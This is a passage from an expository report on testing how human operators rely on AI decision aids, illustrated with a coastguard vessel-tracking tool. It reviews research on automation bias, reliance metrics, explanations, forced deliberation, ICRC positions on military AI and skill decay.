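| Baseline: always following the better of the tool and the officers | 160 |
| Benchmark: choosing the right side in every disagreement | 185 |
| The best possible score when following the tool 47 times | 178 |
| What the officers achieved | 162 |

The benchmark is 25 decisions above the baseline, which is the most the officers could add. They lost 7 of the 25 by following the tool too often (a reliance loss of 28%) and another 16 by following it on the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 64%). They gained only the remaining 2. The coastguard would gain more by giving officers better evidence about each vessel than by telling them to be more sceptical.

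The benchmark of 185 assumes that a perfect judge could always tell who was right. If some errors can't be detected from the screen, the true maximum is lower and the discrimination loss is smaller than it looks. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases. Their method works with payoffs as well as counts, so a coastguard could assign a larger penalty to a missed sinking than to a needless launch.

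Guo and colleagues applied this distinction when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law-school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed the over-reliance but found that it accounted for little of the loss, most of which came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

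### Why testers plant errors

RSR counts only the cases in which the operator is right and the AI is wrong, and these are rare when the AI is good. At sea, 200 tracks would yield 12 or 13 such cases. If the tool were right 99% of the time, the same 200 tracks would yield about one. Even with the 25 cases in the coastguard test, an observed RSR of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Waiting for errors to occur in service would take too long and put sailors at risk.

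Researchers have planted errors at very different rates. Schemmer and colleagues made the AI wrong on half of the reviews, and *Knowing About Knowing* included two misleading answers in every batch of six logic problems. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used mazes, and in its easier conditions the AI was wrong on 6 of 30 questions, in random positions. The AI was also wrong on 2 of the 10 practice questions beforehand, so the later errors did not come as a surprise to participants.

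The tool's real errors make better test cases than invented ones. An invented error may look absurd, or it may lack the cue, such as a high swell, that would let an officer recognise it at sea. Testers can collect real errors by running the tool on old tracks with known outcomes.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour under test, because an operator who keeps finding mistakes has reason to check more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI to evaluate résumés. Those with a higher-quality AI read less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. If watch officers react similarly, a test with many errors will make them look more vigilant than they are at sea, and the 88% forecast above will be wrong because it assumes their behaviour stays the same.

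The forecast could be too low. Officers who relax will catch fewer errors but also override fewer good outputs, so their average may rise towards the tool's 90% while more of its errors go uncorrected. A coastguard that watched only the average could mistake declining vigilance for improvement.

To measure the effect, testers can randomly split the officers into two groups and give both the same 50 key tracks. They then add other tracks so that the tool is wrong 20% of the time for one group and 10% for the other. If officers in the 10% group hold less often on the key tracks, the results from the 20% group need correcting. Testers should tell all officers the tool's normal accuracy afterwards, or they may return to duty believing that it fails twice as often as it does.

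### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a large test of this kind in medicine. In a remote-monitoring scenario, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI notes marking relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. Ratings counted as good if they were high for patients who went on to have an emergency and low for the others.

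Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's news release about the study, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), gives rounder figures of 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse. These percentages are changes in performance as measured by the concern ratings, not shares of patients misjudged.

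Many of the misleading predictions concerned patients whom participants judged easily and correctly without AI, using the evidence on the screen. Automation bias is therefore a much more plausible explanation than missing information. Participants did not reliably recognise when the AI's predictions were wrong, and seeing a prediction appeared to change how they thought about the patient. The researchers believed participants were still trying and had not consciously left the decision to the AI.

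The AI's notes did little to help participants. According to the university, they followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the notes beside the bar did not support the prediction. A designer could reasonably try a less prominent bar, though the study did not test one.

The figures describe the extremes of the AI's performance, so they do not show whether such a tool would do more harm than good on an ordinary ward. Almost all the participants were students, and none could check on a patient in person. They rated their concern, but a worried nurse still has to decide whether to call a doctor. The comparison of good, mediocre and poor predictions is still worth copying. Morey and colleagues recommend reporting each separately, because frequent small benefits can hide a rare disaster in the average.

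### The better of the human and the AI

Many experiments show only that people do better with an AI than without it. A stricter test compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the combination. These yielded 370 effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

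| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, the AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended strongly on which was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when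 to overrule the AI. The coastguard's officers, like the people judging hotel reviews, are less accurate than their tool, scoring 74% at sea against its 90%.

Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages poorly predict how any particular interface will perform. Researchers also chose which tasks to study, and these may not resemble real work. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to support a recommendation.

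Newer studies have not overturned the main finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, again found that humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the team's earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the losses were disappearing. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new losses overlap, so there is no good evidence that the losses have grown. Only 171 of the effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest could not show whether the AI would have done better without its human partner.

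When the law or safety requires a person to decide, the AI alone is arguably the wrong baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the comparison with unaided humans is useful in such cases. If the coastguard must keep an officer in charge, the rise from 74% to 88% is a sound reason to adopt the tool. The tool's own 90% still matters, because it shows that officers using this interface fail to act on some correct outputs they were shown.

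Testers should also choose the stronger member using different data from the final comparison. In a small trial, chance makes one of the two look better than it is, so choosing the stronger member from the same data gives the team a slightly inflated score to beat.

### Who follows too readily

Reliance also depends on who is using the tool. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. They asked people to identify aircraft with help from either an AI or a human, and varied how competent that aid sounded.

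The researchers had predicted that reliance on AI would follow a curve. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as was warranted. The results supported this. Respondents with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the aid's described competence also affected reliance.

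The researchers measured people's background in AI rather than assigning it, so the curve does not prove that a course on AI would change how much someone relies on the tool. Testers still have reason to record how much each operator knows about AI and to recruit some who know only a little. A trial made up of the tool's enthusiasts and developers could miss the group most likely to follow it blindly.

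The study tested members of the public on a job that soldiers do. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) later compared the public with people at the US Military Academy, and found the military sample better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. That weakens the case for using the public as a stand-in. The two groups probably differ in education and selection as well as training, so a navy cannot learn from the comparison which of these protects its operators. The paper also warns that military risks can arise from decisions high in the organisation, as they did with Patriot.

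### Whether explanations change reliance

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The reliance measures help explain why. An explanation can make people follow the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, and the two effects may cancel out.

In the hotel-review experiment, half of the participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 39%, compared with 30% for the others, while RSR hardly changed (69% against 72%). This is a modest improvement in telling good advice from bad. The difference in RAIR was only just statistically significant, and even participants who saw the highlights rejected most of the AI's useful corrections.

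Other kinds of explanation have involved a clearer trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations produced a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, meaning that people more often corrected their own mistakes by following the AI's advice. But example-based explanations also produced a lower RSR than no explanation, meaning that people more often abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

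*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received either one combined piece of advice or separate advice for each type of input. Adding a written explanation increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. Separate advice measurably reduced how often people overrode errors.

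In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less. These are correlations, and people who are already sceptical may be more likely to check the evidence. Participants' questionnaire scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice, so testers cannot use such a questionnaire instead of a reliance test.

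The clearest success comes from the maze experiments, where explanations that highlighted the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes. A person can check a highlighted path by following it to see whether it hits a wall, which in a hard maze is much quicker than finding the way out. A fluent paragraph may offer no such check, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining their logic. The paper hypothesises that supporting explanations would do more good if they appeared only when the user's trust was low.

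For the coastguard, the explanation "flagged because speed fell to zero beside a reef" is therefore more promising than a paragraph about risk, because an officer can check both facts on the chart. Whether it works depends on how officers respond when the tool is wrong. Testers should compare RAIR and RSR separately with and without the explanation, and plant enough errors to detect a fall in RSR.

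### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

A test that asks for a first answer adds a step the operator might not take at sea, where the flag may appear before she has looked at the track. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their method. Someone who has just worked through a case is better prepared to challenge the AI, and she may also cling to her first answer. They think this anchoring may explain the low RAIR in their experiment. A test with first answers could therefore underestimate how readily operators will follow bad outputs in service.

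The effect does not appear in every study. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, some participants saw the AI's recommendation at once and others only after making their own prediction. They found no clear differences between the groups in accuracy or rates of false positives and false negatives. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined because the two groups had different baselines and benchmarks. If one group had more to gain from the AI, the groups could score equally without having used it equally well.

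The objection doesn't apply if the interface will ask for a first answer in service. Otherwise, testers can avoid the problem by having one group of officers judge the tracks without the tool and another group judge the same tracks with the tool's output visible from the start. For interface B, the comparison might look like this.

| | Officers without the tool | Officers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
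| Tracks the tool gets right | 75% right | 95% right |
| Tracks the tool gets wrong | 62.5% right | 25% right |

The bottom row shows the harm bad outputs do, even though nobody gave a first answer. The nurse study also compared ratings made with and without AI. Testers who use this design can't calculate RAIR and RSR for individual officers, because they don't know what each officer would have answered alone. They also need more officers, because the groups will differ by chance.

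Testers can also have each officer judge the tracks alone, then judge them again with the tool some weeks later. This restores the individual comparison, but she may remember some tracks and change her mind about others for reasons unrelated to the tool. Testers can estimate this drift by including tracks that she judges alone both times. As a third solution, Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a statistical model on unaided answers to estimate what the operator would have answered alone. The model's estimates will be least reliable for unusual cases, which are often the important ones.

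A coastguard that wants to keep the two-answer test can also measure the distortion by asking for a first answer on a random half of the tracks and showing the tool's output immediately on the other half. If officers catch 25% of the tool's errors when they answer first and only 15% when they don't, 15% is the better estimate of the share they would catch with an interface that shows its flags immediately.

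### Workload and time to override

An officer who has recognised an error still has to correct it before it does harm, often while doing other work. Horowitz and Kahn treat time pressure and task difficulty as well-established influences on automation bias. A test with one track at a time and no deadline could therefore greatly overestimate how well officers would perform on a busy watch.

Testers can vary workload by changing the number of vessels, radio calls and simultaneous flags, while keeping the key tracks the same. Afterwards, officers can rate the load on a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, whose scales include mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The ratings show whether the busy version felt busier, but testers need RAIR and RSR at each level of load to tell whether decisions suffered.

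The pattern of change suggests what to fix. If busy officers hold less often against both bad and good outputs, they are probably accepting the tool's answer to save effort. If they hold less often against bad outputs but just as often against good ones, they are losing the ability to tell them apart, perhaps because they no longer have time to look at the chart. A lighter workload on watch might help in both cases, but showing the relevant evidence beside the flag is more likely to help in the second.

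Whether an operator can override the output in time depends on how long all the required steps take together. The officer described earlier had forty seconds to dismiss a flag and needed a supervisor's code to do it. A timed trial might give the following averages.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the flag | 6 |
| Call the vessel and hear the reply | 22 |
| Decide | 4 |
| Obtain and enter the supervisor's code | 14 |
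| Total | 46 |

She will usually be six seconds late, however good her judgement. Without the code she would need about 32 seconds, but she could still miss the deadline on nights when the skipper is slow to answer. Testers should therefore report the average time and the share of overrides completed before the deadline at realistic levels of traffic.

Late overrides should also count as failures in the reliance scores. If four of the ten holds in the coastguard test came after the deadline, RSR falls from 0.40 to 0.24. The expected score at sea then falls from 88% to 87%, even if every other answer was on time. The loss looks small because the score averages all vessels, most of which the tool classifies correctly.

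The interface's default when the officer does nothing also affects the results. If a flag launches the lifeboat unless she cancels it, a slow officer appears to follow the tool too much. If nothing launches until she approves, an equally slow officer seems to ignore good flags. Testers who saw only the outcomes might recommend that officers trust the tool less with the first interface and more with the second, even though both officers ran out of time.

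A short drill can separate the time an officer needs to judge the output from the time she needs to work the controls. Testers tell her in advance that the next flag is wrong and ask her to cancel it as fast as she can. If she takes 30 seconds to cancel it, the coastguard should simplify the cancellation procedure before changing her training. If she cancels in 5 seconds during the drill but takes 50 seconds on an ordinary track, she needs faster access to the evidence or a tool that raises its flags earlier.

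## Testing whether operators deliberate before they decide

If a tool is right nine times in ten, an officer who approves every output without looking at the tracks has about a 12% chance of a perfect score over 20 tracks. Testers could probably catch her by planting errors, but that wouldn't show how the officers who pass reached their answers, and some may have cancelled a flag on a hunch. Testers have to examine what happens before the decision to tell whether an officer weighed the output or simply approved it.

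### Why the judgement matters as well as the result

Armed forces have less freedom than a coastguard to judge officers only by whether their answers are right. The Geneva Conventions mandate the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to protect people affected by armed conflict. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to determine whether it is lawful and to remain accountable for that determination. In the ICRC's view, they may use an AI's output, but only alongside all the other information reasonably available. It warns that someone who launches an attack solely on the basis of an output is acting as a human "rubber stamp". On this view, the approval is a failure even if the target later proves to be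 lawful.

Operators need to deliberate partly because some questions they face have no correct answer for a tool to find. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) gives the example of deciding whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A tool can estimate the number of casualties, but a person has to judge whether that number is excessive. Deliberation also matters ethically, because an officer who never assessed an attack cannot explain afterwards why it was justified, and nobody can hold software responsible in her place.

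Testers can draw several checks from the ICRC's preliminary recommendations. The ICRC says users should be able to challenge an output and compare it with other sources. It also says armed forces should consider deliberately slowing down at certain points, which it calls tactical patience, and should review afterwards how users responded to the outputs. The ICRC is concerned that when a system merges several analyses into one output, the user may have nothing left to decide except whether to trust the system. Testers should therefore check that an operator can still reach the separate pieces of evidence.

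None of this binds a coastguard on a rescue. But a coastguard may have to explain to a family why no lifeboat came, and saying that the tool didn't flag the boat would be a poor explanation.

### What testers can record

Testers can record five signs of deliberation but cannot observe it directly. An officer who knows what they are recording can fake any of these signs.

| What testers record | What it misses | How an officer could game it |
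|---|---|---|
| Evidence she opened before deciding | Evidence she read on the main screen, and whether she took any of it in | Open every window and close it again |
| Alternatives she considered | Alternatives she weighed without naming them | Enter the same stock alternative every time |
| Her response to contradictory information | Good reasons for discounting it | Override whenever a contradiction appears |
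| Quality of the reasons she recorded | Skilled recognition she can't put into words | Copy the tool's explanation |
| Time before deciding | What she did with the time | Wait before pressing the button |

Software can log which evidence an officer opens, without disturbing her. The log is more informative if testers decide beforehand which evidence matters on each track, since opening the wave-height display on a rough night counts for more than opening four irrelevant windows. Testers can check whether she read the evidence by questioning her about it. In an experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted before they could give a final answer. A coastguard could ask about the chart in the same way, but it should ask after the decision and only on a few tracks, because a question beforehand makes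 officers read what they would otherwise have skipped.

An alternative explanation is worth counting only if it fits the specific facts of the case, as "anchored to fish" does for a vessel that has stopped in shallow water. "Possible equipment fault" is too general because it fits every track. Testers can also ask what observation would distinguish the alternative from a real emergency. An officer who has considered the alternative will have an answer, such as whether the skipper replies on the radio.

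Raters need to score operators' recorded reasons without knowing the tool's output or the outcome, because they tend to rate reasoning more highly when the decision turned out well. They can also compare the reasons with the log, which may show that an officer cited a wave height she never looked up. Even honest, well-argued reasons don't reliably indicate how good a decision is. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), two groups of doctors diagnosed written cases with an AI's help. The groups scored almost the same on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, but one scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

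A form's default answer can make operators' responses hard to interpret. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked veterinary radiologists to estimate how likely each finding was, using a slider that started at 0%. About three quarters of the estimates stayed at 0%, and the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists were certain the finding was absent or had left the slider alone. A form that starts blank avoids this problem.

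### Why decision time is a poor proxy

Time is the easiest of the five to collect, but used alone it can miss the effect of showing the AI's output earlier or later. Some of the radiologists saw the output with the X-ray, while others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The two groups' median times per image differed by only 13 seconds, and their averages were almost identical (189 and 191 seconds). Yet the radiologists who saw the output with the X-ray agreed with the AI more often, and those who recorded a diagnosis first seldom revised it.

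People also vary greatly in speed. The fastest radiologist averaged slightly more than a minute per image and the slowest more than six. Some reported that false flags made them search for things they eventually decided weren't there, so a long time can reflect a misleading output. Fogliato and colleagues also had to guess when participants had taken a break, and discarded every image that took more than 15 minutes.

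A short decision time can at least rule out deliberation. For example, an officer who decides in three seconds did not use a chart that takes five seconds to load.

### Keep the output and change the evidence

A more direct test holds the tool's output fixed and changes the evidence around it. Suppose the tool flags a vessel that has stopped near a reef, with the same confidence score in two versions of the case. In one, the skipper doesn't answer the radio and a passing ferry reports smoke. In the other, the skipper answers calmly that he has anchored to fish. An officer who deliberates should launch the lifeboat only in the first version, while one who follows the flag will launch it in both.

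A coastguard could build the test as follows.

1. Change only evidence that the tool doesn't use, such as radio calls. If the tool did use it, the same output might be impossible in both versions, and officers might notice.
2. Ask a panel of experienced officers, with plenty of time and knowledge of the tool's accuracy, to judge both versions. Keep the pairs where they agree that the right decision changes.
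3. Give half of the officers one version and half the other. Alternatively, show each officer both versions some weeks apart, with different names and positions.
4. Include some pairs where only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the vessel's name. Officers' decisions should stay the same.
5. Repeat the test with the flag removed, to see how officers treat the same evidence without it.

The results might look like this.

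| | Launched, evidence of distress | Launched, evidence of safety | Effect of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the vessel | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Tool does not flag it | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

The officers respond strongly to the evidence when there is no flag, so they evidently know what it means, but once a flag appears most of them launch regardless of what the skipper says. The coastguard would therefore learn little by testing their knowledge again. It should find out whether flagged cases lead officers to stop looking at the evidence or to look at it and discount it. It can use the log of opened windows to help tell which.

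An officer could pass the test by following a single rule, such as cancelling whenever a skipper answers. Testers can guard against this by changing different kinds of evidence and by including a reply too garbled to settle the matter. They should also put some of the changed evidence where she has to look for it. If it always appears on the main screen, the test won't show whether she searches.

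The same design would work in a military simulation. The tool labels a building as a weapons store in both versions of the scenario, but in one version recent footage shows families moving in. A commander who approves the attack equally often in both versions is rubber-stamping the tool's output, as the ICRC warned.

Some researchers have varied the output instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If the mammograms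 with correct and incorrect suggestions were equally difficult, even the experts often followed the suggestion over what they could see. The high error rate makes these figures a poor forecast of performance in a clinic. They also don't show whether readers failed to examine the image or examined it and then deferred to the suggestion.

Ordinary records can sometimes provide a rough version of the test. The veterinary AI displayed a red flag once its confidence in a finding reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look much the same on the X-ray, but only those above it carry a flag. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above, a rise of 28 points. Among those who answered before seeing the output, the rise was 15 points. The flags can hardly have caused that rise, because this group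 changed so few answers after seeing them. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer estimate of the flag's influence than the full 28 points.

### Showing the output first or second

Designers often assume that operators will think harder if they answer before seeing the AI's output. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends hiding the AI's prediction until the clinician has made a preliminary choice, and says this leads to a more objective assessment of the AI. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues supports only part of this. They asked 19 radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight answered before seeing it.

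| | Output shown immediately | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Sought a second opinion on a critical finding the AI had missed or rejected | 22% | 9% |
| Rated the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

*For findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

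Answering first made the radiologists more independent, but they then gave the AI little attention. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed more of its errors, but they appear to have taken disagreement with it more seriously, since they more often wanted a second opinion from a colleague. The second-opinion rates are very uncertain because some participants never asked for one. Testers should still measure deliberation over the case separately from deliberation over the AI's output, because the same interface can encourage one and discourage the other.

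The radiologists who answered first also disliked the arrangement. They rated the AI 2.5 on a seven-point scale for helping them work faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group, although both groups took about the same time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it tiresome to reopen a case they have just finished.

Everett and colleagues tried to make it easier for doctors to reconsider a case. Their system, built on GPT-4, displayed the doctor's and the AI's analyses together, marked where they disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors using conventional resources alone scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. The trial was too small to tell whether the order affected these scores, although seeing the AI's analysis first did produce better final diagnoses and next steps.

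Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the doctors who answered first often revised their work. Their scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. At least 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. The combined display may explain the difference from the radiologists, but the trial had no group without it, and diagnosing a written case is a different task from reading an X-ray. About a third of the doctors who answered first sent the AI no further messages, yet all of that third changed their answers, so counting messages would have missed their response.

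Doctors who answered first took a little longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

The order also affected the AI's analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own ideas. Designers can prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives hers.

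### Prompts, delays and deadlines

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick, habitual decision to make the person think. Medicine and aviation used them long before AI, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time helped them. One design made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI.

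| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing participants to think helped when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It did not improve their total score because, judging from the averages, their scores when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also notes that forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions, and suggests treating them as a way to change how much mental effort the task takes. With a more accurate AI, the losses on correct outputs would have a larger effect on the total score.

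Participants found the forced-thought designs more complex. They also tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when using the designs they liked and trusted more, so a coastguard that chose its interface by operator preference might pick the one that encourages the least thought. Forced thought helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, it raised their scores on cases the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. The other participants' scores rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

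Later papers are more cautious about how widely such results apply. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who enjoy effortful thinking less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and harm performance.

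Listing options to consider or avoid, instead of recommending one, may not make people more critical of the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared an AI that recommended a treatment with versions that gave one of these lists. With either list, good and poor advice shifted participants' choices by amounts that did not differ significantly. When the AI wrongly listed good plans as ones to avoid, those plans' share of participants' choices fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

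Deadlines need a separate test because they limit how long people have to check the output, whereas a 30-second wait gives them time to think before it appears. A coastguard can measure their effect by running the changed-evidence test with different time limits. Suppose changing the evidence shifts the launch rate by 5 points when officers have 20 seconds, 30 points when they have 40 and 35 points when they have 80. Forty seconds is then a sensible minimum. If the tool can give only 20 seconds' warning, the coastguard should treat it as in effect making the decision, and approve it only if it is safe to use that way.

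### Should deliberation be compulsory when the AI is more accurate?

Requiring people to reconsider the advice of an AI that is more accurate than they are can do harm. The veterinary AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its output immediately and 90% for those who had to think first. The gap may be wider elsewhere. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal-medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they attempted. Those cases are harder than everyday ones, and the figures compare doctors with an AI but don't measure the effect of compulsory deliberation. But if anything like that gap existed on a ward, doctors who overruled the AI after careful thought would often be wrong, and their patients would be harmed.

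Defenders of compulsory deliberation can accept these results and still question whether accuracy on past cases will last. The ICRC points out that armed forces try to deceive each other and keep changing their tactics, so the data behind a tool can go out of date soon after a conflict begins. A tool with an excellent record may then be wrong in a way that only a person with another source of information would notice. For some decisions, comparing accuracy doesn't make sense. Zhou and Greipl, writing for an ICRC blog in 2024, argue that the law's contextual assessments cannot be converted into numbers. An AI that identifies vehicles better than a commander is not necessarily better at judging how much harm to civilians would be excessive.

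However, deliberation may not be enough to protect people. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl questions the ideal of a perfectly rational person controlling a neutral tool. She gives the example of a system that detects threats from the way people walk and wrongly flags a disabled civilian. An operator who shares the system's assumptions may think carefully and still agree. Greipl expects time for critical engagement to help but not to be sufficient. That is a good reason to examine a system's assumptions long before anyone uses it, but not to drop the operator's assessment.

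The case for compulsory deliberation is therefore strongest where the law requires a person to make the judgement, or where the operator has evidence that the AI lacks. It is weakest for routine classifications that testers can check against the truth, where the operator sees only what the AI sees. A coastguard, for example, could require officers to deliberate only when other evidence conflicts with the AI's output. Suppose the tool is wrong on 100 of 1,000 tracks, and 60 of those errors fall among the 150 tracks where the evidence conflicts. If officers deliberate on those 150, correct 45 errors and wrongly overturn 15 good outputs, the number of right decisions rises from 900 to 930. On the remaining 850 tracks, the officers have no evidence of the tool's other 40 errors. If they had to deliberate there too, and corrected 5 errors but overturned 25 good outputs, the total would fall to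 910. At 30 seconds a track, deliberating on the 150 tracks takes 75 minutes, and deliberating on all 1,000 takes more than eight hours.

The selective rule works only if the conflicts are reliably detected, and it does not help catch the 40 hidden errors, so the coastguard should still investigate a random sample of the tracks that officers pass without question. Under the ICRC's position, a commander deciding on an attack could not adopt this rule, because she must assess all the information reasonably available even when nothing appears to contradict the output.

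## How skill is lost and how a trial can measure it

If officers deliberate only where other evidence conflicts with the tool's output, they no longer judge 850 of every 1,000 tracks themselves, and they lose the practice those tracks used to give them. To test for the resulting loss of skill, a trial has to separate several causes of poor unaided performance.

### Skills that fade without use

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the problem of skill loss in industrial plants where machines had taken over control and operators watched for faults. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who only monitor may become inexperienced again. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.

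Operators who still make the decisions can also lose skill. Bainbridge pointed out that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out the answer.

Bainbridge's case was mostly argument. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, measured the effect of disuse by combining 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test at once, and took another after a period without practice. The measure of loss was:

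d = (later score − score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

A d of −1 means that scores fell by one standard deviation, so a person who was average after training would now score better than only about a sixth of the group's post-training scores. The average loss was −0.95. Losses were larger on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and larger on tasks scored on accuracy than on tasks scored on speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Reading vessel tracks is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most. An officer out of practice might therefore answer as quickly as before but be wrong more often, and a test that recorded only her speed would miss the loss.

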